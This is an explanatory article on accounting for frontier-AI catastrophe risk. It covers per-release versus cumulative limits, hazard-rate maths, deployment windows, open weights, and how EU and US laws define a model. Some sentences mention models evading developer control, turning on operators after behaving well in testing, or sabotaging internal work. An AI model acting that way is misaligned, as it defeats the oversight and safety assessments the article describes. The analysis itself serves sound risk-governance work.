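# Per-model and cumulative accounting of catastrophe risk from frontier AI

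## What a limit on catastrophe risk counts

Companies that build the most capable AI models, and the governments that regulate them, have to decide how much risk of a catastrophe is too much. One way is to set a risk limit, for example that a model should not be released if doing so carries more than a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a stated harm. Someone must first decide which risks to count toward the limit. Per-model accounting compares each model's risk with the limit separately. Cumulative accounting compares the combined risk of several models, years or developers with the limit. The same models can therefore be within the limit under per-model accounting but over it under cumulative accounting.

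### Frontier models and catastrophes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, but newer models have long since overtaken them. Lawmakers usually go by the amount of computation used in training, because they want a measure they can check early. The EU's AI Act, for instance, classes a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

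There is no agreed threshold for how much harm counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). xAI sets its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. A draft federal bill from Anthropic would use more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The monetary thresholds alone differ more than a hundredfold, so "a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe" means little unless the size of the harm is specified.

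### Risk before and after safeguards

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A driver has reason to care about both flat tyres, which are likely but mild, and head-on collisions, which are unlikely but severe. Safety engineers also distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains with safeguards in place (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). An AI model that can explain how to make a pathogen has a high inherent risk. Its residual risk depends on how well refusals, filters and monitoring hold up against people seeking those instructions, and on whether anyone can steal the model and run it without those safeguards.

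Absolute risk is all the risk that remains after safeguards. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in a baseline, a state of the world chosen for comparison. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a major biological attack next year is 1.1% with a certain model on the market and 1.0% in the baseline. The absolute risk is 1.1% and the marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. Koessler and colleagues mostly prefer marginal risk for dangers that AI worsens, such as cyberattacks, but they want it stated as an absolute increase rather than a relative one, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is a far larger loss than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

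Developers disagree about which baseline to use and how much weight to give marginal risk. Anthropic assesses the absolute risk that remains, but its policy also lets comparisons with competitors' models influence a decision. When such a comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety.

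### Where the idea of a limit comes from

Other dangerous industries have used risk limits for decades. For a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely, the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts a rate of no more than one per billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. When the risk falls between two limits like these, the operator must usually keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

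Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the first detailed case for doing the same with frontier AI. They observed that much of the risk comes from a small number of company decisions, such as whether to begin a large training run or release a model. A company accepts some risk with each of these decisions, but no company appeared to have stated how much it would accept. A limit might be that the probability of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

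The best argument Koessler and colleagues make for setting a risk limit in advance, and I think an uncomfortable one for any company, is that a developer with a finished model and a risk estimate has every incentive to find that estimate acceptable. A limit fixed beforehand stops the developer from choosing a standard to fit the estimate. It also lets a company compare different kinds of danger, since expected deaths from cyberattacks and from biological weapons can be measured on the same scale. But a limit also tempts companies to produce low estimates, which is easy because estimates of AI risk are so imprecise. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies define risk limits, use them to work out which model capabilities are too dangerous, and for now base most decisions on those capabilities.

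### Why companies measure capability instead

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give people with only basic training meaningfully more help in making known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021 could. OpenAI can still release such a model, but must first put strong enough safeguards in place.

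Most companies chose capability thresholds, which the research organisation METR found in nine of the twelve company policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Regulators have since taken a similar approach. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to define risk tiers by capability, with risk estimates optional, and California's SB 53 calls for large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities.

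The reason is mostly practical. A tester can give a model a set of virology problems and count the right answers, but nobody can observe the probability of an event that has never happened. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the developers' industry body, contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little history to go on, may face unprecedented kinds of failure, and would have to model how a whole society responds to the technology. The Forum still calls risk limits the most direct link between risk and effects on society, and expects them to become more useful if estimation improves.

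Capability thresholds leave out likelihood. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how probable the harm was. Ziosi and colleagues add that such thresholds often neglect outside circumstances, such as who is trying to attack whom. A capability score also applies to a single model and covers no period of time, so it is the same whether ten thousand people use the model for a month or a hundred million use it for five years, and whether its developer runs one such model or ten. A company that relies on capability thresholds alone never has to decide over what period, or across how many models, to count its risk.

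This choice also matters when a developer has to justify where it sets a capability threshold. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-way relationship between the risk limit, the measured capability and the strength of the safeguards, in which any two determine the third. To work out the third, the developer builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, with a probability for each step. For instance, experts might judge which hacking tasks a model would have to manage before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company rose by ten percentage points. The developer then uses those tasks as the test. If the limit is vague, the capability threshold derived from it will be vague too.

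Numbers in a company's framework can be mistaken for probabilities of catastrophe. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI aims to keep its models' answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry questions, and their dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK. These are test scores, and converting them into probabilities of catastrophe would require the kind of risk model that Campos and colleagues describe.

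### Whether anyone has set a number

Early in 2025, Campos and colleagues wrote that no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance of this kind. In December, Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve published frameworks and found none that expressed the acceptable risk as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI and xAI had given figures for severity, but neither made clear what probability of that harm it would accept. No company had documented a process for arriving at such a figure.

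Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI and graded the companies against the framework by Campos and colleagues, which SaferAI also produced. The low grades therefore partly measure how much the companies' practices differ from SaferAI's own framework. The finding that the probability is missing doesn't depend on the grades, since anyone can check the documents for it.

The situation had not obviously changed by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute, with evidence up to June 3, complained that company frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, and it advised Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. The EU code and SB 53 both leave developers to set the levels. Anthropic's draft bill, as TechSpot reported it in October, attaches numbers to the harm. A risk limit would add how probable that harm must be before a model counts as threatening it.

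In the frameworks and rules that these reviews cover, numeric limits on the probability of an AI catastrophe appear only as proposals and illustrations. According to both founding papers, regulators have more right than companies to set these limits. Campos and colleagues want companies to state their own limits until regulators do, because a company that chooses its safeguards has already accepted some level of risk, even if outsiders can't see it.

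### What the number is counted over

Koessler and colleagues list several things that anyone setting a limit must specify beyond a probability and a harm. Each of them changes how strict a given number is.

One thing that defines a limit is the set of scenarios it covers. American regulators used to apply three separate limits to a rocket launch, each of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three hazards combined. The total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but a reader who compared the new limit with one of the old ones would think the rule had become more than three times as lenient.

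What a limit counts also depends on where harm occurs and how the model contributes to it. The US nuclear regulator considers individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within fifty miles, but harm from an AI service may occur anywhere in the world. Koessler and colleagues would require, at a minimum, that the harm would not have happened without the model. They also suggest that a limit might cover only direct effects, including attacks by malicious users but not the hardship of workers whom AI displaces.

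Risk limits also differ in their units of time. Aviation counts per flight-hour and nuclear power per reactor-year. The same aviation limit can be written as one failure in a billion flight-hours or, as Campos and colleagues give it, one in 114,155 plane-years. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest twelve months, which suits the business calendar, but they note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so an attack that began with a model's help could fall outside the window.

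Campos and colleagues prefer to express a limit as probability times severity per unit of time; where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a described scenario with a probability attached. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a large language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) "enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure". This is clearer than most of what companies have published, but it leaves open whether the 10% applies to each model, to each company's models together, or to every language model in the world. They define tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, which suggests the last reading, but they describe a procedure that each developer carries out for itself. If ten developers each allowed themselves 10%, society would be accepting much more than 10%.

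The missing piece is the unit of assessment, which is whatever a risk figure is counted over. Four units cover most of the cases that come up with frontier AI:

- Release: the figure covers one decision to make a model, or a new version of it, available. A driver who wonders whether to set out in tonight's fog is judging a single trip.
- Model lifetime: the figure covers everything from the model's first use until nobody can use it any longer. The equivalent for a car is the chance of a serious crash at any point between the showroom and the scrapyard.
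- Developer-year: the figure covers all the models that one company has in use during a year. An insurer looks at a taxi firm this way, by the crashes of the whole fleet.
- Industry-year: the figure covers all developers' models during a year. A transport minister counts deaths on all the country's roads, and the total can be large even though almost every trip ends safely.

Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000, and the evidence on a new model supports an estimate of 1 in 2,000 for its first year of use. If the developer counts only that year, the model is within the limit. If customers use it for four years at the same yearly risk, its lifetime risk is over the limit. If the developer runs five such models at once, each with its own separate risk, the company's combined risk for the year is also over the limit, although each model is within it alone. With several more developers in the same position,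 the industry's combined risk for the year is far over the limit. The test results and the limit are the same in every case, so a developer that reports only "1 in 2,000" has not shown whether it is within the limit.

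## Stating what a figure covers and converting it to other units

A complete risk claim names the harm, the models, the period and the safeguards along with the probability. An invented one might read:

> If Model A's weights stay on the company's servers and its filters work as well as they did in testing, there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that its use between 1 March 2027 and 28 February 2029 will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

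A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The sentence is clumsy, but it makes clear what the figure covers. An outsider who thinks that customers will still be using Model A in 2031, or that someone will steal the weights, knows which part to dispute.

The proviso at the start can hide a lot of risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone steals the weights, and a 1% chance of such an incident if they do. Theft then adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, so the full risk is about twice the stated one. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) treats these provisos as a separate step. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Before arguing about how the AI will behave, the developer has to justify its assumptions about the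 setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the weights, or that companies with permission to retrain the model will follow the terms of service.

### Counting harm by the incident

The harm in the example follows the wording of California's SB 53. The text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The model must also have done one of several listed acts in that incident, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

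California's damage threshold for catastrophic risk applies to each incident separately. One cyberattack that costs $1.2 billion is above the threshold, but forty unconnected attacks that cost $100 million each are all below it, although together they cost $4 billion. One reason to count per incident is that a threshold on yearly totals would classify a large amount of ordinary crime as a catastrophe. But a model that made medium-sized attacks far more common could do enormous damage without adding to catastrophic risk as California defines it.

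The legislators did not define "single incident". If a malicious program spreads to a thousand companies in a week, it is unclear whether that is one incident or a thousand, and whether the damage counts depends on which it is. A developer who uses the phrase should add a rule, for instance that all the harm from one piece of malicious code, or from one release of a pathogen, is part of the same incident.

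### Adding up releases

With the harm settled, a risk per release converts into a risk for many releases by a short calculation. Let p be the probability that one release contributes to a catastrophe. The probability that it does not is 1 − p. If two releases are independent, meaning that the outcome of one makes the outcome of the other no more or less likely, the probability that neither contributes is (1 − p) × (1 − p). For n independent releases it is (1 − p)^n, and the probability that at least one of them contributes to a catastrophe is therefore

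1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, the combined risk from n releases is very close to n times p. With two releases, for example, the exact result is 2p − p², and if p is 1 in 10,000 then p² is 1 in 100 million. Multiplying works well while the product stays below a few percent. Above that it overstates the risk, and the product can even exceed 100%. Twenty releases at 10% each would come to 200%, when the true figure is 88%.

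In a hypothetical industry, five developers each release five models a year, and each release has a lifetime risk, from first use to last, of 1 in 10,000. A regulator has set a limit of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) without stating what it covers.

| Counted over | Releases | Probability of at least one catastrophe | Against a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release | 1 | 0.01% | Within |
| One developer's releases in a year | 5 | 0.05% | Within |
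| All developers' releases in a year | 25 | 0.25% | Over |
| All developers' releases in ten years | 250 | 2.5% | Over |

Each developer can truthfully report that the risk from each of its models is a tenth of the limit and the risk from its releases in a year is half the limit. The industry's total passes the limit with the eleventh release, which comes in the sixth month if there are 25 releases a year. A single developer's total, if counted across years, also passes the limit with the first release of its third year.

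All these figures assume that risks from different models are independent, which is doubtful for models that share training methods and weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues give the same formula for the many AI systems in one company's deployment but call it naive, partly because a developer that catches one system attempting something dangerous will tighten controls before the next attempt.

The count of five releases a year may also be too low. Anthropic published its system card (the document on tests and safeguards that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and in November it announced two more models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is three releases in three months, or twelve a year if the pace held. At 1 in 10,000 each, twelve releases come to 0.12%, so a developer releasing at that pace in the invented industry would exceed the limit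 by itself. Three months is weak evidence for a yearly rate, and a stricter definition of a new model might reduce the three to two or one. Still, the developer's margin in the table is only a factor of two, and the way it counts its releases could eliminate that margin.

### Risk per step and risk over time

The formula for n releases assumes that each release carries the same risk however long the model stays in use. Some dangers work like this, but others build up for as long as the exposure lasts. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction between state risks and step risks in his book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into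 a new condition, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a medical case with both kinds of risk. A patient with severe heart disease has a small risk of dying each day, which accumulates over months. Bypass surgery carries a much larger risk, but the patient faces it only once.

For a state risk the right tool is the hazard rate, h, which is the risk per unit of time at a given moment. If h stays constant, the probability of a catastrophe within time t is

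1 − e^(−ht)

where e is about 2.718. This is the earlier formula with very small steps. Cut the period into n slices, each with a risk of ht/n, and as the slices get thinner (1 − ht/n)^n approaches e^(−ht). For small risks the result is again close to a plain product, h times t. Floods are a familiar case where the product is no longer good enough. The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* gives a house on land with a 1% yearly chance of flooding a 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage. Multiplication would have given 30%.

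The two formulas can give different results for the same model. Suppose the 1 in 10,000 risk from the example builds up evenly over two years of use, so that h is 0.005% a year. If customers use the model for four years instead, its lifetime risk doubles to 0.02%. If all the risk came at release, the lifetime risk would stay at 0.01% however long they used it.

Whether a state risk or a step risk is the better description depends on the danger. Misuse looks mostly like a state risk, because each month gives more people the chance to get round the safeguards. A model that behaves well in testing and turns on its operators at the first real opportunity looks more like a step risk. The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, but it is referring to humanity's whole transition to advanced AI. Bostrom also models the launch of superintelligence as one event, though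 he concedes that in practice there may be a long series of small advances and deployments. For a single commercial release, it seems safer to allow for both kinds of risk. If s is the one-off risk at release, h the hazard rate per year and t the years of use, the lifetime risk is 1 − (1 − s)e^(−ht). With s at 0.004% and h at 0.003% a year, two years of use give the familiar 0.01% and four years give 0.016%.

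The distinction also matters when developers speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider a sequence of risky technological "experiments", each with a risk that does not depend on how many others are under way at the time. Running the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. If developers in the invented industry fit ten years of releases into five, the risk from a year's releases rises from 0.25% to 0.5%, but the total for all 250 releases stays at 2.5%. A limit on risk per year would restrain the faster schedule, unlike a limit on risk per release.

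"The industry's yearly risk" can mean two things. The 0.25% in the table is the risk that the models released in one year will *ever* contribute to a catastrophe, not the risk that a catastrophe happens during that year. Suppose developers release 25 models every 1 January, each with a hazard rate of 0.005% a year, and withdraw them after two years. In the first year 25 models are in use, and the risk for the year is about 0.125%. From the second year on, 50 are in use, and the risk is 0.25%. The two figures then agree, but only because developers withdraw models as fast as they release them. In a growing industry, the risk during a year is lower than the eventual risk from that year's releases, and a developer who wanted a smaller number could quote the first as if it were the second.

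### Deployment windows

A lifetime risk is hard to estimate because it requires a forecast of what attackers will be able to do with a model years from now. Clymer and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using a deployment window, the period for which the developer asks to operate its systems. In its safety case, the developer has to show that the probability of its systems causing a catastrophe during the window is below an acceptable level (their example is 0.1%). To keep operating the systems after the window closes, the developer needs a new assessment, much as nuclear plants have to renew their certification. Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep checking the safety case during the window, and to revoke the certificate if new evidence undermines the case.

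This makes the claim much easier to test. A developer can make some predictions about hacking tools over the next twelve months, and if the tools improve faster than expected, the next assessment can account for that.

How strict a limit of 0.1% per window is depends on the length of the window, which Clymer and colleagues don't fix. If windows last a year, a developer that uses its full allowance each time runs a risk of about 1% over ten years. If they last three months, there are forty windows in ten years and the risk is nearly 4%. Shorter windows improve safety by requiring more frequent checks, but they also permit more total risk unless the limit shrinks with the window. Starting a new window doesn't cancel the risk from earlier ones, so someone has to keep a running total.

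The meaning of a risk figure also depends on which systems it covers. Clymer and colleagues apply the 0.1% limit to everything the developer proposes to deploy together, including the supporting software and staff. In their example, this covers OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4 and the contractors who review flagged outputs. A developer with five models could put them all into one safety case and keep the total risk under 0.1%, or write five cases and allow a total of almost 0.5%.

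Harm that arrives late, such as an attack with a slowly built biological weapon, can still fall outside the window. The invented claim about Model A avoids this problem because its dates apply to the use of the model, not to the incident. A developer that also wants an end date for the harm should state it separately and allow enough time for attacks that are slow to prepare.

### Withdrawing a model, and models that nobody can withdraw

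Most frontier developers host their models, which means they keep the weights on servers they control and customers send in requests. A developer can switch off access to a hosted model, which stops new misuse by customers but doesn't bring the remaining risk to zero. People keep whatever the model has already given them. The weights usually still exist, and a thief could run them without the company's filters. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes "storage", so a model that a developer has retired to a disk can still be a source of that risk. Deleting every copy would remove the risk of theft from then on.

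A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot later withdraw the model, even if a reassessment reveals a danger. Copies spread to computers the developer doesn't know about, and users can remove the safeguards by further training. The risk claim therefore covers a period with no end. At any constant hazard rate h above zero, however small, the probability of a catastrophe by time t is 1 − e^(−ht), which approaches 1 as t grows.

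In practice the hazard rate will change over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a changing rate for civilisation as a whole, and the same mathematics applies to one model. If H is the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). This probability stays below 1 only if H is finite, which requires the rate to fall towards zero fast enough. For example, if an open model's yearly risk starts at 0.005% and halves every year, the sum never exceeds 0.01%, so the developer can give a lifetime figure.

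The rate might well fall like this, as defenders learn to stop the attacks that a given model makes possible and attackers move on to newer models. It might also rise for a while, as people find better ways of using old weights. Clymer and colleagues discuss this as progress in scaffolding, the software that users build around a model to get more out of it. They suggest that a developer could monitor this progress and reassess when scaffolding advances. That is sound advice for a hosted model, but it helps little once a model is on thousands of hard drives. The developer of an open model has to make its safety case before release, based mainly on what the model cannot do even after hostile retraining.

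Suppose again that every model in the invented industry has a hazard rate of 0.005% a year. If developers withdraw each model after two years, and withdrawal ends its risk, the probability of a catastrophe within the first ten years is about 2.3%. If developers instead publish the weights of every model, and the hazard rates never fall, 250 models are in circulation by the tenth year and the ten-year probability is about 6.6%. The second calculation is deliberately pessimistic. But the lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 applies only to a model that is withdrawn after two years, so a developer that publishes the weights can't use that figure.

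### The time units in published risk models

The most detailed attempts to quantify AI risk estimate it per calendar year. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate the annual damage from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds at every necessary stage, and the damage per successful attack. Experts supply a range for each quantity, and a computer draws many random combinations from these ranges to find the spread of possible totals. The result is a statement such as "there is an X% probability of more than Y dollars in annual cyber damage."

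The result is a yearly total of harm, so it can't be used directly in a claim about single incidents, the unit SB 53 uses. Expected damage of a billion dollars a year might come from a thousand small thefts or from one disaster every few decades. But the inputs to the estimate allow a conversion. For example, if ten groups each make four attempts a year, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, and a successful attack has a 2% chance of costing more than a billion dollars (all invented numbers), the expected number of attacks that costly is 0.004 a year. The probability of at least one in a year is then 1 − e^(−0.004), or about 0.4%.

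Some published methods have no built-in time unit. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) place likelihood and severity in broad bands, on the scale of powers of ten, because they think the evidence is too thin for exact probabilities. According to Murray and colleagues, the paper's suggested formula multiplies the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. None of the three terms includes a time period, so the result has no definite meaning until someone specifies one. Bands this wide can also hide a change of unit. In the example, one release and one developer's yearly releases both fall in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and only the industry's total falls in the next band up.

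A calendar year is also a poor measure of how much use a model gets. Converting the aviation limit from flight-hours to one failure in 114,155 plane-years assumes that the plane is in the air for all 8,760 hours of the year. For a plane that flies 3,000 hours a year, the same limit is one failure in about 333,000 calendar years. AI has no agreed equivalent of the flight-hour. If a developer estimates a yearly risk from a trial with a million users and then opens the model to a hundred million, the old figure no longer applies, even though the model and the length of the period are the same.

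The yearly figures from Murray and colleagues are also awkward to convert because they depend on how capable the attackers' AI is, as measured by benchmark scores, and are not tied to any one product. Two companies selling models with the same score would get the same estimate of annual damage. Adding the two estimates would count the same attackers twice, and dividing one estimate between the companies would require knowing which model the attackers chose.

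## Deciding what counts as one model

A per-model risk limit is ambiguous until someone decides what counts as one model. Suppose a developer trains one large model and sells five versions of it over a year, each with a separate lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000. Each version just meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 if it counts as its own model, but if all five count as one model, their combined risk is about 5 in 10,000, five times the limit. The definition can also affect how much testing a version gets, because a new model usually gets a full assessment and a change to an old one may get much less.

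### Why the boundary is hard to draw

A frontier model starts with pre-training, a long and expensive training run on a huge amount of text and other data that gives the model most of its general abilities. The developer then trains it further on smaller amounts of data, called fine-tuning, to make it follow instructions, write code or refuse dangerous requests. From one pre-training run, a developer can make a chatbot, a coding assistant and a version for biologists that refuses fewer requests. All three have similar knowledge, but the biologists' version could be considerably riskier.

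A developer that hosts its model can also replace the weights and keep the product's name, so customers notice only that the answers have changed. The risk can also change while the weights stay the same. A model that could previously only describe a cyberattack may be able to carry one out if it is given a web browser and permission to run programs.

Model families make the boundary even harder to draw. A developer may sell a large model alongside a smaller one trained to imitate it (distillation), or a cheaper copy that stores the weights less precisely (quantisation). It may also merge the weights of two versions into a third. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) name these three techniques as reasons it is hard to tell where a model begins and ends.

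A developer's staff may use a model for months before its release, and during that time someone could steal the weights, or the model could sabotage the work it is helping with. Lifetime risk runs from first use, so it includes this period, which a figure that starts on the release date omits.

If every small change creates a new model, a developer can stay within a per-model limit indefinitely, because each version gets a new allowance. Each change will also look minor compared with the previous version, so the developer may never see a reason for a full assessment. But if the definition of a model is very broad, the developer can answer any question about a new version by pointing to an old assessment of "the same model". It helps to decide separately which versions share a risk figure and which changes require new tests.

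### The European rules

The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run. Anything the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) later does to the model, before or after it goes on sale, is part of the same lifecycle "rather than giving rise to new models". The chatbot, the coding assistant and the biologists' version would therefore count as one model in the EU, as long as the same company made them from the same run. A per-model risk limit, if the EU had one, would have to cover all three together.

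The Commission applies a different rule to companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, this test never applies to the original provider. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the cutoff is 10²⁵. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff for a model with systemic risk is a third of the EU's general threshold of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

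The Commission treats the same fine-tuning differently depending on who does it because the original provider of a model with systemic risk already has to assess that risk throughout the model's lifecycle. An outsider has no such duty until the Commission counts it as a provider. The Commission also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification by someone else would change the risk.

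Computation is a crude measure of how much a modification matters, though. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases where fine-tuning quickly and materially changed an open model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original computation. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold. It calls the threshold indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore still act on a dangerous modification that used little computation, although a company that relied on the one-third figure would have some grounds for complaint. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

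A broad definition of a model would be dangerous if one assessment covered the model's whole lifecycle. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by committing companies that sign it to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and to lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of time, training computation or user access. They also send the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable.

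The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computation per answer, a change in how people use the model, and a serious incident with a similar model. If the cause is a deliberate change, the company must finish a new full assessment before putting the changed model on the market. This rule covers the silent update and the new web browser if the change is material. The company must also send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it among the most capable within a month, or it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

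To qualify, a model has to pass a comparison with a "safe reference model". The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. And the company must know of no other difference, for instance in safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. A model that passes for a given risk doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* called the clause "pretty broad ranging".

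The clause seems to prevent one kind of drift, because a reference model must have been through the full assessment itself. If version 2 skipped parts of the assessment because it resembled version 1, version 3 apparently can't use version 2 as its reference and has to go back to version 1. The exception is for models that were on the market before the code was published in July 2025. They can serve as references without a full assessment under the code, provided the company knows enough about them and has no other reason to think their risks unacceptable.

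The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, but providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. On a literal reading of the broad definition, a 2026 update to a model first sold in early 2025 is still the old model, so its provider could try to claim the later deadline.

### California and New York

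California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations in its first run and 2 × 10²⁵ in later training is therefore a frontier model, at 1.1 × 10²⁶. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and counting method, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), so a developer can't avoid either law by dividing a model's training into stages.

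The computation count determines which models the laws cover, but not which new versions need new paperwork. Under the text of SB 53 that AGORA archived, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". If the developer is large, meaning it has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the report must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results.

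California's legislators did not define "substantially modified". They require each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified, and then to follow that framework. A developer might set a numerical test, or it might write that senior staff will decide case by case, in which case it would be hard to show that they had broken the rule. Smaller frontier developers also have to report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so the public may never learn what they count as substantial.

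The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses nearly identical wording. It sets civil penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Rulemaking power could become an important difference between New York and California. The New York office that administers the Act can make rules to implement it, and might use that power to define a substantial modification. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the required review doesn't cover "substantially modified", and the department can only make recommendations.

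Both states require the public report when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to outsiders for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A model that only the company's own staff use doesn't trigger the report, however capable it is. Instead, large developers send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer can specify another reasonable schedule in California, but in New York the office has to agree to it.

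### Adding up small changes

The American laws let developers define what counts as a substantial change, so the developers' own policies matter a lot. Nine of the twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contain some commitment on when or how often to evaluate models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had an unusually explicit rule for small changes. The rule no longer applies because Anthropic has moved to periodic Risk Reports that cover several models at once, but it is still a useful example of how to write a trigger.

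Under that policy, Anthropic first ran a preliminary check on new models and, where needed, existing ones. It then carried out a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. A model met this description if either of two things was true:

- Its performance on automated tests in risky subjects had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in "effective compute" would bring.
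- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

Effective compute includes better methods as well as more computation. If a new training technique makes a model perform as well as one trained the old way with four times the computation, effective compute has risen fourfold. The company tracked fine-tuning by elapsed time because it had no good way to measure how much fine-tuning added. It also admitted that how to measure effective compute was still an open research question. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment even if neither condition applied.

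The starting point for measuring growth matters more than the fourfold threshold. Suppose a developer fully assesses a model on 1 January and then releases monthly updates, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The developer tests again promptly whenever effective compute has grown fourfold or six months have passed.

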